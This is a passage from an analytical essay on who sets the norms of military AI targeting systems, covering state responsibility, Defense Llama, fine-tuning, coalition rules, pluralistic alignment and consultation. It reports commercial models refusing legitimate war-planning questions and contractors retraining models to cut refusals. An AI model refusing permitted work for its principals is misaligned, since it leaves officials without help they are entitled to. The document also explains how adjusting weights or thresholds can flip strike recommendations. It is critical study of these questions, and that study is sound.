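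States that want binding rules could also write a treaty outside the weapons convention. Canada did this in the 1990s, after the convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined the new treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on targeting software could be much stricter than anything those three would accept, but it would bind none of them. It might not even stop its members from using their systems. The 2008 treaty against cluster bombs lets members fight alongside states that still use them, and NATO governments would probably insist on a similar clause for Maven.

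## Should each state set the norms of the systems it uses?

A shared legal minimum doesn't settle how sure an analyst must be, whose deaths count or how many deaths are too many. The state that uses a system is the obvious candidate to decide these questions, because it will be accountable for the result.

Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has joined, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, even if a supplier in California chose their system's threshold. In September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan, Georg Klein, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Although the aircraft and bombs were American, German prosecutors investigated Klein, and German courts heard compensation claims from victims' families.

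If Germany is responsible for such an order, German officials have a strong claim to decide whom the system labels a fighter on the officer's screen, and German lawyers need to be able to explain that setting to a judge. A foreign supplier's default could also lead an officer to break a treaty that her country has joined but the supplier's has not.

The Kunduz case also shows that this accountability may achieve little. The prosecutors dropped the investigation, the courts rejected the claims, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately. A state's responsibility for a strike is a reason to let it choose the norms, but that responsibility doesn't make every choice acceptable.

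### Building a national model

France has gone further than most American allies in using its own models. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral. According to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), the models will run on French infrastructure, and Mistral will fine-tune them on defence data. RSIS's *France’s Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, points out that the ministry's new AI supercomputer has an American design and American chips. France therefore depends on foreign suppliers for the hardware it needs to retrain its models, although the chips do not determine who counts as a civilian.

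The country where a model was developed is also a poor guide to its values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey answers from the three countries. None of the models was closest to respondents from its own country, and the Chinese model was furthest from Chinese respondents.

Some domestic systems have also learned from foreign ones. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). A model trained this way may pick up some of the other model's judgments along with its skills.

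### Defense Llama

Most states cannot build a leading model, so they adapt an existing one. An early example is Defense Llama, the military version of Meta's Llama, which Scale AI trained on doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy (Scale AI, *Defense Llama*, 2024).

Scale AI's main motive was to reduce refusals. Dan Tadross, who ran its federal work, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that ordinary models refused some questions about war planning even on classified networks. He said an officer whose model recommends a diplomatic solution during an exercise will slam the laptop shut. Scale AI trained Defense Llama to imitate example answers, then used human feedback to give it the tone of an intelligence report. In a demonstration for a reporter, it discussed how to destroy a hardened building near a civilian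 site, including how far away the civilians were. Another commercial model declined to answer.

Advice to try diplomacy first also reflects a norm. It may be useless to an officer assigned to plan an attack, but a commander who can choose whether to attack might want it. In this case, a contractor decided how often the model should give such advice.

A model trained on legal texts may still apply them badly. Scale AI's website showed Defense Llama recommending bombs of up to 2,000 pounds for destroying a concrete building with little collateral damage. The question did not say where the building was. Targeting experts told The Intercept (2024) that the answer was useless and contained errors, and that a trained person would have challenged the question. Scale AI replied that the example was never meant to show what the deployed model could do. The Pentagon has since added general commercial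 models to its AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so it now uses both adapted and unadapted models.

A state that adapts a model also needs a test based on its own rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents one for the United States, with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best of the 21 models tested scored 95.4%. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Other questions, such as one about an American general's financial disclosure, would be useless abroad.

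### Separate settings and the right to inspect

Allies could instead share one system and keep separate legal settings for each country. A Norwegian officer and an American one would look at the same building, but the software would apply each country's definition of a fighter and rule on later deaths.

Allies that share a platform can each apply their own norms only if it stores observations separately from legal labels. For example, each ally can classify a man for itself if the platform records that he handles an armed group's money, but not if it records only one country's conclusion that he is a "fighter". Separate settings for each state also cannot correct what a model failed to learn, such as how to recognise an unfamiliar gesture of surrender.

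A buyer can ask for the right to inspect and change the software, but suppliers may grant less than the label "open source" suggests. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal*, a commentary from a European think tank, discusses new American software for operating drones from different manufacturers. The software is nominally open source, but developers at two European drone makers said they could not see substantial parts of the code, and the US Air Force controls the updates.

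Export rules can limit a buyer as well. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow cruise missiles, but at first Ukraine could not fire them at targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data needed American approval. ECFR recommends opening the code to every participating government and having an independent multinational body certify and distribute it. If the United States refuses, ECFR wants Europe, Canada and Ukraine to build their own system.

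Source code would show how ordinary software applies its rules, but it would reveal much less about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. With a neural network, a ministry would need the right to test the model, retrain it and keep using an old version rather than accept an unwanted update.

### What survives retraining

In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) argues that a "sovereign" model made by fine-tuning a foreign one keeps most of what matters from the original, including its knowledge, cultural defaults and licence terms. Câmara founded a company that develops rival models, and the paper's evidence on cultural defaults comes from earlier studies.

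Tuning a model for military use can leave its refusal rate almost unchanged. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found that one military-tuned model refused 96.7% of a set of sensitive military questions, compared with 97.0% for its base model.

Political limits may spread with a model in the same way. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests and changed only the country. The Chinese-developed models, including those that anyone can download, were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. Every copy of a model includes any limits its developers trained into it, though the experiments could not separate such limits from filters in the surrounding software.

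But retraining can change these limits. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how researchers retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to questions it had previously avoided. The retrained model refused fewer political questions and could still reason well.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that fine-tuning can largely determine a model's stances. They trained the same small Llama model on two sets of example answers. On immigration, training on one set raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, while training on the other barely changed it and made the model more supportive of immigration. Later training on human preferences usually made little difference. But the study started with untuned models, and a ministry will often start with one a company has already tuned.

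This evidence suggests that a ministry can change the behaviour it trains for, but other behaviour may stay the same or change in unintended ways. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that after a model was trained to prefer certain sports teams, its support for gay marriage sometimes fell from 9 out of 9 to 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct the Polish model's answers for the five demographic groups it matched worst. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, but the worst-matched groups were now elderly Chinese people instead of Americans. An army that trains a model to write shorter orders should therefore repeat its tests on civilian harm afterwards.

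### Local knowledge and local standards

When officials call for "context-sensitive" AI, they may mean that a system should understand the place where it operates, or that it should apply a different standard to the people there. Understanding the place reduces mistakes, but applying a different standard can mean that some people's lives count for less.

Suppose that 5% of the men in a district are fighters, and that 80% of fighters carry rifles. If only one civilian man in 500 carries a rifle, the probability that an armed man is a fighter is

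(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.002) ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose that a wedding is taking place in another district, where two civilian men in five bring rifles to celebrate. The same calculation gives

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.10.

A force with a threshold of 0.9 would flag the armed man in the first district but not the wedding guest. The force applies the same standard in both places, though it needs to know about wedding customs to apply the standard correctly.

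A force applies a different standard abroad if it keeps the 0.9 threshold for suspects at home but uses 0.8 for suspects abroad. By the earlier formula, wrongly flagging a civilian counts less than half as much abroad as at home, and better knowledge of weddings would not justify that difference.

Real policies are harder to classify. In 2013 Barack Obama's administration required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed in strikes outside areas of active hostilities. In 2017 Donald Trump's administration exempted parts of Somalia, so villagers there lost a protection without having done anything differently. A defender could say that troops in combat need help too quickly to wait for near certainty, but that reason would apply equally if the bystanders were American. If the force would not relax the rule for Americans, it is giving the Somalis a lower standard of protection. Designers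 can make such a difference visible by using local knowledge only to estimate probabilities and by requiring commanders to give a written reason whenever they change the threshold.

Fine-tuning gives a model only some of the knowledge it needs of a country's norms. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested models on the norms of different countries. Training improved their scores by between 4.5 and 11.8 percentage points, but no model reached 79%. It also made them easier to mislead, and when a prompt stated a false norm, the trained models resisted it at most 15.3% of the time. If an officer wrongly wrote that only militants carry rifles in a district, such a model would probably accept it. Training on examples of false norms taught the models to resist them, but their scores still stayed below 79%.

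### When the government is the danger

A military government could order its software to treat every man in a rebellious province as a fighter. Deliberate attacks on civilians are unlawful everywhere, but a supplier has little power to prevent them once it has handed over a model that the buyer can retrain. If the supplier keeps enough control to stop such a government, it can also interfere with a responsible one. No contract can fully resolve this problem, so the supplier's choice of customer matters more than the wording of its usage policy.

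Some critics think AI ethics avoids this problem by looking for principles everyone can endorse. In 2019 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls condensed several sets of principles into five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Democracies and dictatorships can both agree to words like these. The critics argue that an agreement with an authoritarian government must be either insincere or incompatible with human rights. They also doubt that "human control" means much where an officer who refuses an unlawful order risks prison. They want democracies to write their own norms for military AI.

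The critics are right that states can describe opposite policies in the same words. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese-developed models were especially likely to refuse to help organise people, even for peaceful rallies supporting the government. A security agency with similar priorities could use targeting software to look for organisers, and would not consider this an error.

A government's type is a poor guide to how it treats foreigners in war. China has joined Additional Protocol I, while the United States has not. Israel holds competitive elections, but the people of Gaza cannot vote in them. Democracies tend to have freer courts and newspapers, which can expose a bad setting in a system. Those institutions are a better reason to trust a buyer than its type of government, and a supplier can check whether they can scrutinize the army in question.

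### When norms change with the government

Democratic governments also change their norms. In 2022 the Biden administration adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm from American operations, and about 200 people worked on it, according to ProPublica. Under Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The Intercept (2026) reported that the department also scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

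In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department could no longer adequately protect civilians in conflict zones. A former official at the centre called even this report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security reported that senior officials had asked Hegseth to rescind the Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm, but cuts had already left the department without many of the people and tools needed to carry it out.

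CBS News reported in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) that the Pentagon acknowledged its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excluded deaths from strikes on boats. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that the policy reversal contributed to more casualties. That is plausible, but the total alone cannot prove it. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States did not attend talks on protecting civilians at NATO headquarters in September 2026, although it had helped found the group.

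Elected governments are entitled to change policy, and the change could have gone the other way. Rose and Allam report that Hegseth consulted top commanders before the cuts, and that senior officers advised keeping the programme. For decision support, the practical danger is that a change goes unnoticed. Each system should keep a dated record of its settings and who changed them, and allies who share the system should be able to read the record.

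### Those without a vote or a budget

None of this gives the people under attack a say. A German voter can punish a minister for a careless strike, but an Afghan villager cannot. Control by a supplier or another government would not give the villager a vote either. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for outside limits on any attacker's choice of norms than for control by a foreign company.

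Cost is a separate problem. Fine-tuning can be cheap. Czolgowski and Iyasele needed fewer than 1,200 training examples and under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Secure computers, good data and staff who can test the result cost far more. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon raised a $100 million agreement with Scale AI to $500 million in May. The contract covers data and decision-making work in general, so it is not the price of customising one model, but few defence ministries could afford anything similar.

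Language adds to the cost. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. Câmara found that a widely used commercial system from 2024 needed 6.8 times as many tokens for a text in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, as for the same text in English. An Ethiopian ministry working in Amharic would pay more per page and could fit less text into each request. Câmara also lists eight checks that a buyer can run without seeing inside a model, such as asking the same question in ten fresh sessions and counting the different answers. Small states could share the cost of such tests even if their laws differ.

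### Following the strictest rule

When states with different norms fight together, they could agree to follow the strictest applicable rule. If one ally requires a 0.9 probability that a target is lawful before attacking and another requires 0.99, the joint system would use 0.99. If one ally counts an armed group's financiers as civilians, the joint estimate of civilian harm would include them. No ally would then have to help with a strike that its own law forbids, and people in the area of a strike would be protected by the strictest rule that any ally accepts.

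If every ally must approve a strike, the number of strikes a coalition loses depends on how much the allies' objections overlap. Suppose ten allies would each approve 90 of 100 proposed strikes. If they all object to the same ten, the coalition can still carry out 90. If their objections are unrelated, it can carry out about 35, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. Some of the lost strikes would have killed civilians for little gain, but others might have stopped a rocket crew from shelling a town, and a coalition that counts only the deaths it causes would leave out the people killed there.

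It is not always clear which rule is strictest. One ally may forbid the mass collection of civilians' phone data, while another requires the use of every feasible source to check whether families are inside a building. Following the first rule protects privacy but can make the second harder to follow. The coalition would have to decide in advance which protection takes priority.

The strongest ally also has an incentive to opt out. The United States could fly missions outside NATO's procedures, as it did over Kosovo, whenever a joint rule blocked a strike it wanted. The strict rule would then not protect people near those targets, and the allies might know less about the targets than before. Other states could loosen their published rules to avoid blame for blocking strikes, or a coalition's leader could invite only partners with loose rules.

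A narrower version would apply the strictest rule among only those states that contribute aircraft, bases or data to a particular strike. Dutch conditions on drone footage, for example, would apply even when an American aircraft dropped the bomb. The United States could still attack alone, using its own intelligence, but it would lose its allies' help each time it did. This would give it some reason to accept the stricter rule, provided the platform records where each piece of data came from and the allies are willing to withhold their data.

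## Can one system represent several views, and who should help to write them?

When allies follow the strictest rule, one ally's view determines each strike, and the officer may never see the others. A system could instead show several views, switch between them or combine them into one recommendation. Researchers call this pluralistic alignment. So far the methods work only moderately well, and someone still has to choose which views to include.

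### Three ways to build in several views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can be pluralistic. The model can present the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of ideas the public finds acceptable). It can faithfully follow a view that someone specifies (steerable pluralism). Or it can give each answer as often as a chosen population would (distributional pluralism).

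In the earlier example of a strike on an armed group's command post, a system that showed the range of views would report twelve expected civilian deaths on the ICRC's reading and four under the current US manual, and list the two financiers and six clinic patients who account for the difference. A steerable system in a Dutch headquarters would use whichever reading the Dutch government had chosen. If 70% of military lawyers would call the strike excessive, a system built to match that population would give that answer in 70% of runs.

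That last design would be dangerous in targeting. An officer who submitted the same file three times would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. The design could suit a wargame that simulates how a population might react to a strike.

Showing the range of reasonable answers requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. The roadmap's definition includes any answer that has suggestive evidence or that "significant swaths" of the population would accept. If developers apply this too generously, a fringe legal theory gets as much space on the screen as a settled rule. If they steer the model toward a particular view instead, broad labels encourage stereotypes. A model told to apply "the African reading" of the law would have to invent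 one, since African governments disagree with each other.

### How well the methods work

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the range of views on a question is represented in models' answers. They asked 1,208 Americans for their views on contested questions such as gun control. Participants also voted on one another's statements and rated how well the answers of eight models represented their own view. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups, and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. Each model covered between 35% and 41% of the views. Choosing the most representative of the eight answers for each group would still have covered only 69%.

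Those models are old now, and training can help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model that learned to present several perspectives without a separate model for each community. But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once the user reveals a belief. An officer who wrote that a strike looked lawful might therefore see fewer of the legal interpretations under which it was unlawful.

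Steering is also unreliable, and the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant can make it less reliable. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training, testing whether they could adapt to examples in their instructions, such as one person's earlier survey answers. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose significantly in 7. The paper's own training method usually restored accuracy to about the raw model's level and sometimes raised it above that.

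*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, shows that an average can hide serious errors. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group would accept a strike. A model that swapped the two groups' answers would still predict the overall 50% correctly. The survey also found no eligible work that tested whether models cover the range of views *within* a country or social group, so there is little evidence on whether a model could present the range of opinions among Yemenis.

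Checking only what systems recommend can miss differences in how they decide. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one area it studied, models were about equally accurate but differed widely in how closely they followed an organisation's own way of deciding. Two targeting systems might both reject a strike, one because it takes account of patients in a nearby clinic and the other because it considers the target unimportant. They would disagree about a more valuable target near a clinic.

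### Trials with military medics

The closest thing to a military trial of pluralistic alignment concerns medicine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its In the Moment programme with triage, the choice of which casualty to treat first. DARPA (2025) says it is interested in "difficult decisions where experts often disagree". The programme also helped to fund the roadmap.

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the possible decisions with attributes such as fairness and "moral desert", the idea that a patient's conduct should affect his priority. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has the more serious injuries, and an unsteered model chooses to treat him first. A model steered towards moral desert might make him wait.

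Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), funded by the same programme, tried to make such steering more precise in *Steerable Pluralism*. A language model scores each possible answer on six moral attributes, including care, loyalty and authority. A simple formula then selects the answer whose scores are closest to the user's profile. On everyday moral questions, this picked the right answer 58% to 59% of the time, modestly better than choosing at random. The design has one clear advantage for a ministry, because a lawyer can read the user's preferences in a short profile.

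Slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 US military medical staff. The researchers measured each person's preferences, such as how strongly they favoured patients from their own unit, and then showed them decisions by AI systems with similar or different preferences. When participants had to choose between a system that shared their preferences and an unsteered one, they delegated to the first in 85% of cases. Alignment was much more weakly related to their trust ratings, with a correlation of about 0.22, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

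Britain held similar trials in October 2025. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had been judging was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl. The announcement gives no results. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) explains that the American programme has since moved on to cybersecurity.

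The researchers in these trials count a user's willingness to delegate as a sign of success, which is a mistake when the user's preference is unlawful. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment, so a medic who treats a lightly injured comrade before a badly injured enemy breaks the rule. A system that matched his preference would help him break it, and the match might make him trust the system more. The researchers measured the medics' preferences but did not include the patients who would have to wait.

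### Weighing views that conflict

A system that must give one recommendation needs a way to combine views. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask the similar question of what a person should do when they know the relevant facts but are unsure which moral view is right. When the views' scores can be compared, their default answer is to score every option under each view, weight each view by how likely it is to be correct, and choose the option with the highest weighted sum.

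Suppose a ministry applies this to the command post. Under View A, stopping the fighters now matters most. Under View B, the clinic patients count, and it is better to wait until the clinic has a generator. Under View C, bombing a building with people on its roof is a grave wrong.

| View | Weight | Strike | Delay | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | −5 | 2 | 0 |
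| C | 0.15 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **−2.0** | **2.8** | **0** |

A system that followed the view with the most weight would recommend the strike, because A has more than half the weight and ranks the strike first. The weighted sum for the strike is (0.55 × 10) + (0.30 × −5) + (0.15 × −40) = −2.0, so a system that used weighted sums would recommend delay.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue against simply following one's favourite theory. A medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* shows the attraction of a compromise, although the doctor in it is unsure about facts rather than about morals. She can prescribe one of three drugs. The first will very probably relieve her patient's rash but won't cure it completely. One of the other two will cure him and the other will kill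 him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three. Delay is a similar compromise, because it isn't a disaster on any of the views, even though A favours a strike.

If the weights change to 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, the strike scores 4.5 and delay about 3.3, so the system recommends the strike, although nobody has learned anything new about the building or moved anyone out of it. If B keeps its weight of 0.30, the strike scores higher than delay whenever C's weight is below about 0.046. An official who can lower C's weight from 0.05 to 0.04 can therefore decide whether the system recommends the strike.

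One method is to weight each view by the share of people who hold it, as *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) assumes. This is less neutral than it appears, because the result depends on which population is counted. In the ICRC's survey, 36% of American respondents and all Yemeni respondents said it was wrong to attack fighters in populated towns. If a panel drawn from both countries answered in the same proportions, a majority would call such attacks wrong once Yemenis held more than about 22% of the seats. There is also a philosophical objection, since the weights in *Moral Uncertainty* represent how likely a view is to be right, and a view is no less likely to be right because its supporters are being bombed and were not surveyed.

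### Do the scores mean the same thing?

The weighted sum also assumes that −40 from view C and 10 from view A are on the same scale. If the person writing C's scores had used −4 for a grave wrong, the original weights would give the strike 3.4 and delay 2.8, and the strike would win because of a choice of units.

For views whose scores are not comparable, MacAskill and colleagues discuss "variance voting", which rescales the scores so that every view's scores have the same spread. In the original example, delay would still win, by about 0.74 to 0.51. But this method treats the stakes as equal under every view. If a modest military gain is at stake under A and a massacre is at stake under C, rescaling removes the difference that matters most under C.

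Absolute prohibitions fit even less well. If the strike is forbidden under C whatever the benefit, its score under C is in effect minus infinity, and C blocks it however small C's weight. Szabo and Modgil call an outcome fanatical when a view with few supporters has such an outsized effect. A single pacifist in the sample could block every attack. Yet the ban on attacking a working hospital should block an attack, however many people want an exception. A developer should therefore apply the clear legal prohibitions first and weigh views only on the options that remain.

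Szabo and Modgil also argue that the weight given to each view should depend on the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The insulin may save more people, but only if a military blockade continues, which the robot cannot reliably predict. They would therefore give less weight to a view based on consequences when the robot assesses the insulin option.

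Reducing a view's weight for an option whose effects are hard to predict is sensible, but it can produce strange results. Suppose two views with equal weight both prefer a strike to delay. One scores them 10 and 9, and the other 2 and 1, so the strike wins with a weighted average of 6 to 5. If analysts cannot predict the strike's effects, they might reduce the first view's weight to 0.1 for that option alone, which raises the second view's weight to 0.9. The strike's average then falls to 2.8 and delay wins, although both views prefer the strike. Szabo and Modgil think such reversals need not be errors. An officer would still find such a reversal hard to explain to a court, and the adjustment gives analysts another way to change the answer.

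The sums are more useful for finding out whether a disagreement matters. If delay ranks first under every plausible set of weights and scales, planners can stop arguing about the weights. If a small change reverses the result, the officer needs to know that before relying on the result.

### Showing the disagreement to the officer

A ministry could avoid weights by having its software display the main legal readings side by side. Military lawyers would write these readings in advance, since a model might leave some out. The officer would see the count of twelve next to the count of four, along with the people who account for the difference, and would have to decide. This keeps the legal judgement with a person, as Zhou and Greipl think the law requires.

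Comparing the readings would also take time. If it added two minutes to each target, a force that struck 1,000 targets a day would need more than 33 extra hours of work each day. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which studied political answers, warns that longer responses are harder to read and that including one group's perspective can reduce another group's approval.

Designers could save much of that time by showing a disagreement only when it would change what happens next. The difference between four and twelve matters if it determines whether a senior officer must approve the strike, but a difference between one and two usually would not matter.

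A commander who wants to strike could also pick the most permissive reading on the display. To prevent this, a government could fix its own reading in advance and use the others only as warnings. The system could send the file to a second lawyer when another reading is stricter, but no one could use a looser reading to approve a strike that the government's own reading forbids. The screen should also show who holds each reading. Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest showing how much support each answer has, to avoid a false balance.

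Some armies will dislike the record this creates, because a prosecutor could later use it to show that a commander saw the figure of twelve and attacked anyway. The record would help the families of the dead, who rarely find out what the attacker knew.

### Public input to AI models

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's version, and was about as capable. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that nobody directly evaluated whether this method makes a model represent more people's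 views.

The organisers left out statements that divided the main groups of participants, which is reasonable when writing rules for a general chatbot. But a constitution for targeting written this way would keep "do not bomb hospitals" and omit the statements about how many bystanders may die, where a developer most needs help.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and in 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. The PRISM research project collected the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries. These projects were about general-purpose chatbots, and none asked people to set norms for a targeting system.

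Value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s, starts earlier in a product's life. Designers identify everyone a technology will affect, including people who never use it, such as those who live near a targeting system's targets. They then find out what these people value and adapt the design accordingly.

Clancy and two colleagues question how designers apply this method, because most of the work concentrates on a few values, such as fairness and care, that are typical of educated people in rich Western countries. They also cite research in which ethics guidelines and training had no effect on people's decisions about AI. A designer would probably learn more from asking villagers something concrete, such as what it means in their village when a man carries a rifle, than from asking whether they value fairness.

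### Consulting outsiders and people under attack

Armies have occasionally consulted outsiders about AI. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, held public listening sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities before it proposed ethical principles for military AI. Britain's defence ministry has had an ethics panel that included academics, company employees and a campaigner from Article 36. The panel could only advise. No army is publicly known to have asked the people who live where its drones operate to help set a targeting system's categories or thresholds.

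Some police forces have gone further. In Oakland, California, a nine-member commission reviews surveillance technology in public, and the police need the city council's approval before they buy it. In England, an ethics committee examines data projects at West Midlands Police and publishes its papers. Outsiders could therefore learn in 2020 that a coding error had inflated the apparent accuracy of a tool for predicting serious violence. The force had thought the tool was up to 75% accurate, but the corrected figure was below 20%.

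Outside lawyers could similarly check whether a targeting system fairly summarizes the readings of the law it displays. An army's own lawyers have a reason to describe a rival reading as weaker than it is, so it would be better for lawyers who hold that reading to write the summary.

People who have lived through an attack could contribute knowledge that lawyers and engineers lack. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives inside destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood. At least 70 civilians died. Researchers later interviewed 119 victims and witnesses, who described lasting injuries, ruined homes and lost livelihoods. Former residents of Hawija could help a designer decide which later harms a damage estimate should include. They could also explain when people leave an area after a warning and why some stay.

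Asking a language model to play the villagers would be quicker and safer than consulting them, but probably a poor substitute. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites evidence that a description of a person shifts a model's moral choices much more than the same characteristics shift the choices of real people, so a simulated Afghan farmer would probably be a caricature. The countries whose moral preferences differ most from a model's defaults also tend to have the least data for correcting it. The paper's own method draws on the World Values Survey, which covers about 66 countries and territories. A simulation might still help to test whether a questionnaire is clear, but an army cannot learn anything from it that real residents have not already put into the data.

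### Secrecy, safety and token consultation

An army can't publish its live thresholds, because an enemy who knew that six civilians would stop a strike could keep six civilians nearby. But a panel could still usefully discuss much that isn't secret, such as how old a record of a building may be, whether civil defence workers belong on a list of fighters, and whether a damage estimate should include people who die because the power fails.

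A government could give a few outsiders security clearance to work on questions that do depend on secrets. Britain uses "special advocates", lawyers who see secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it. After reading the evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person. Similarly, a cleared advocate for a village could read the threshold but could not ask the villagers about it.

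Participants' safety is a more serious concern. A person in an occupied town who advises a foreign army may look like a collaborator to his neighbours and the fighters among them. Promises of confidentiality may not protect him. In February 2022 a British official accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them because they feared the Taliban. Interviewing refugees abroad through an independent organisation, without keeping their names, would be much safer. Refugees are not a representative sample of the people who stayed, but they can still identify mistakes.

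Consultation can also be a token gesture. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it announced that it had added one principle, about respect for disability rights, from its public experiment, which had gathered 38,252 votes. That is a small result, though it is more than many consultations achieve. A defence ministry could show that it was serious by publishing what participants asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. It could go further and require a supplier to fix certain faults, such as a gesture of surrender missing from the system, before the system enters service.

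Some people will refuse to take part because their names could make a harmful system look legitimate. This is a good reason to refuse if the army has already decided to use the system and wants help only with its settings. An army is exploiting villagers if it asks them whether five or fifteen of them may die for each militant and later announces that it consulted the community. The survey by Statman and colleagues let people answer that no civilian deaths are acceptable, and a consultation on targeting software should do the same. It should also let people oppose the whole system, and it should publish their objections with the results.
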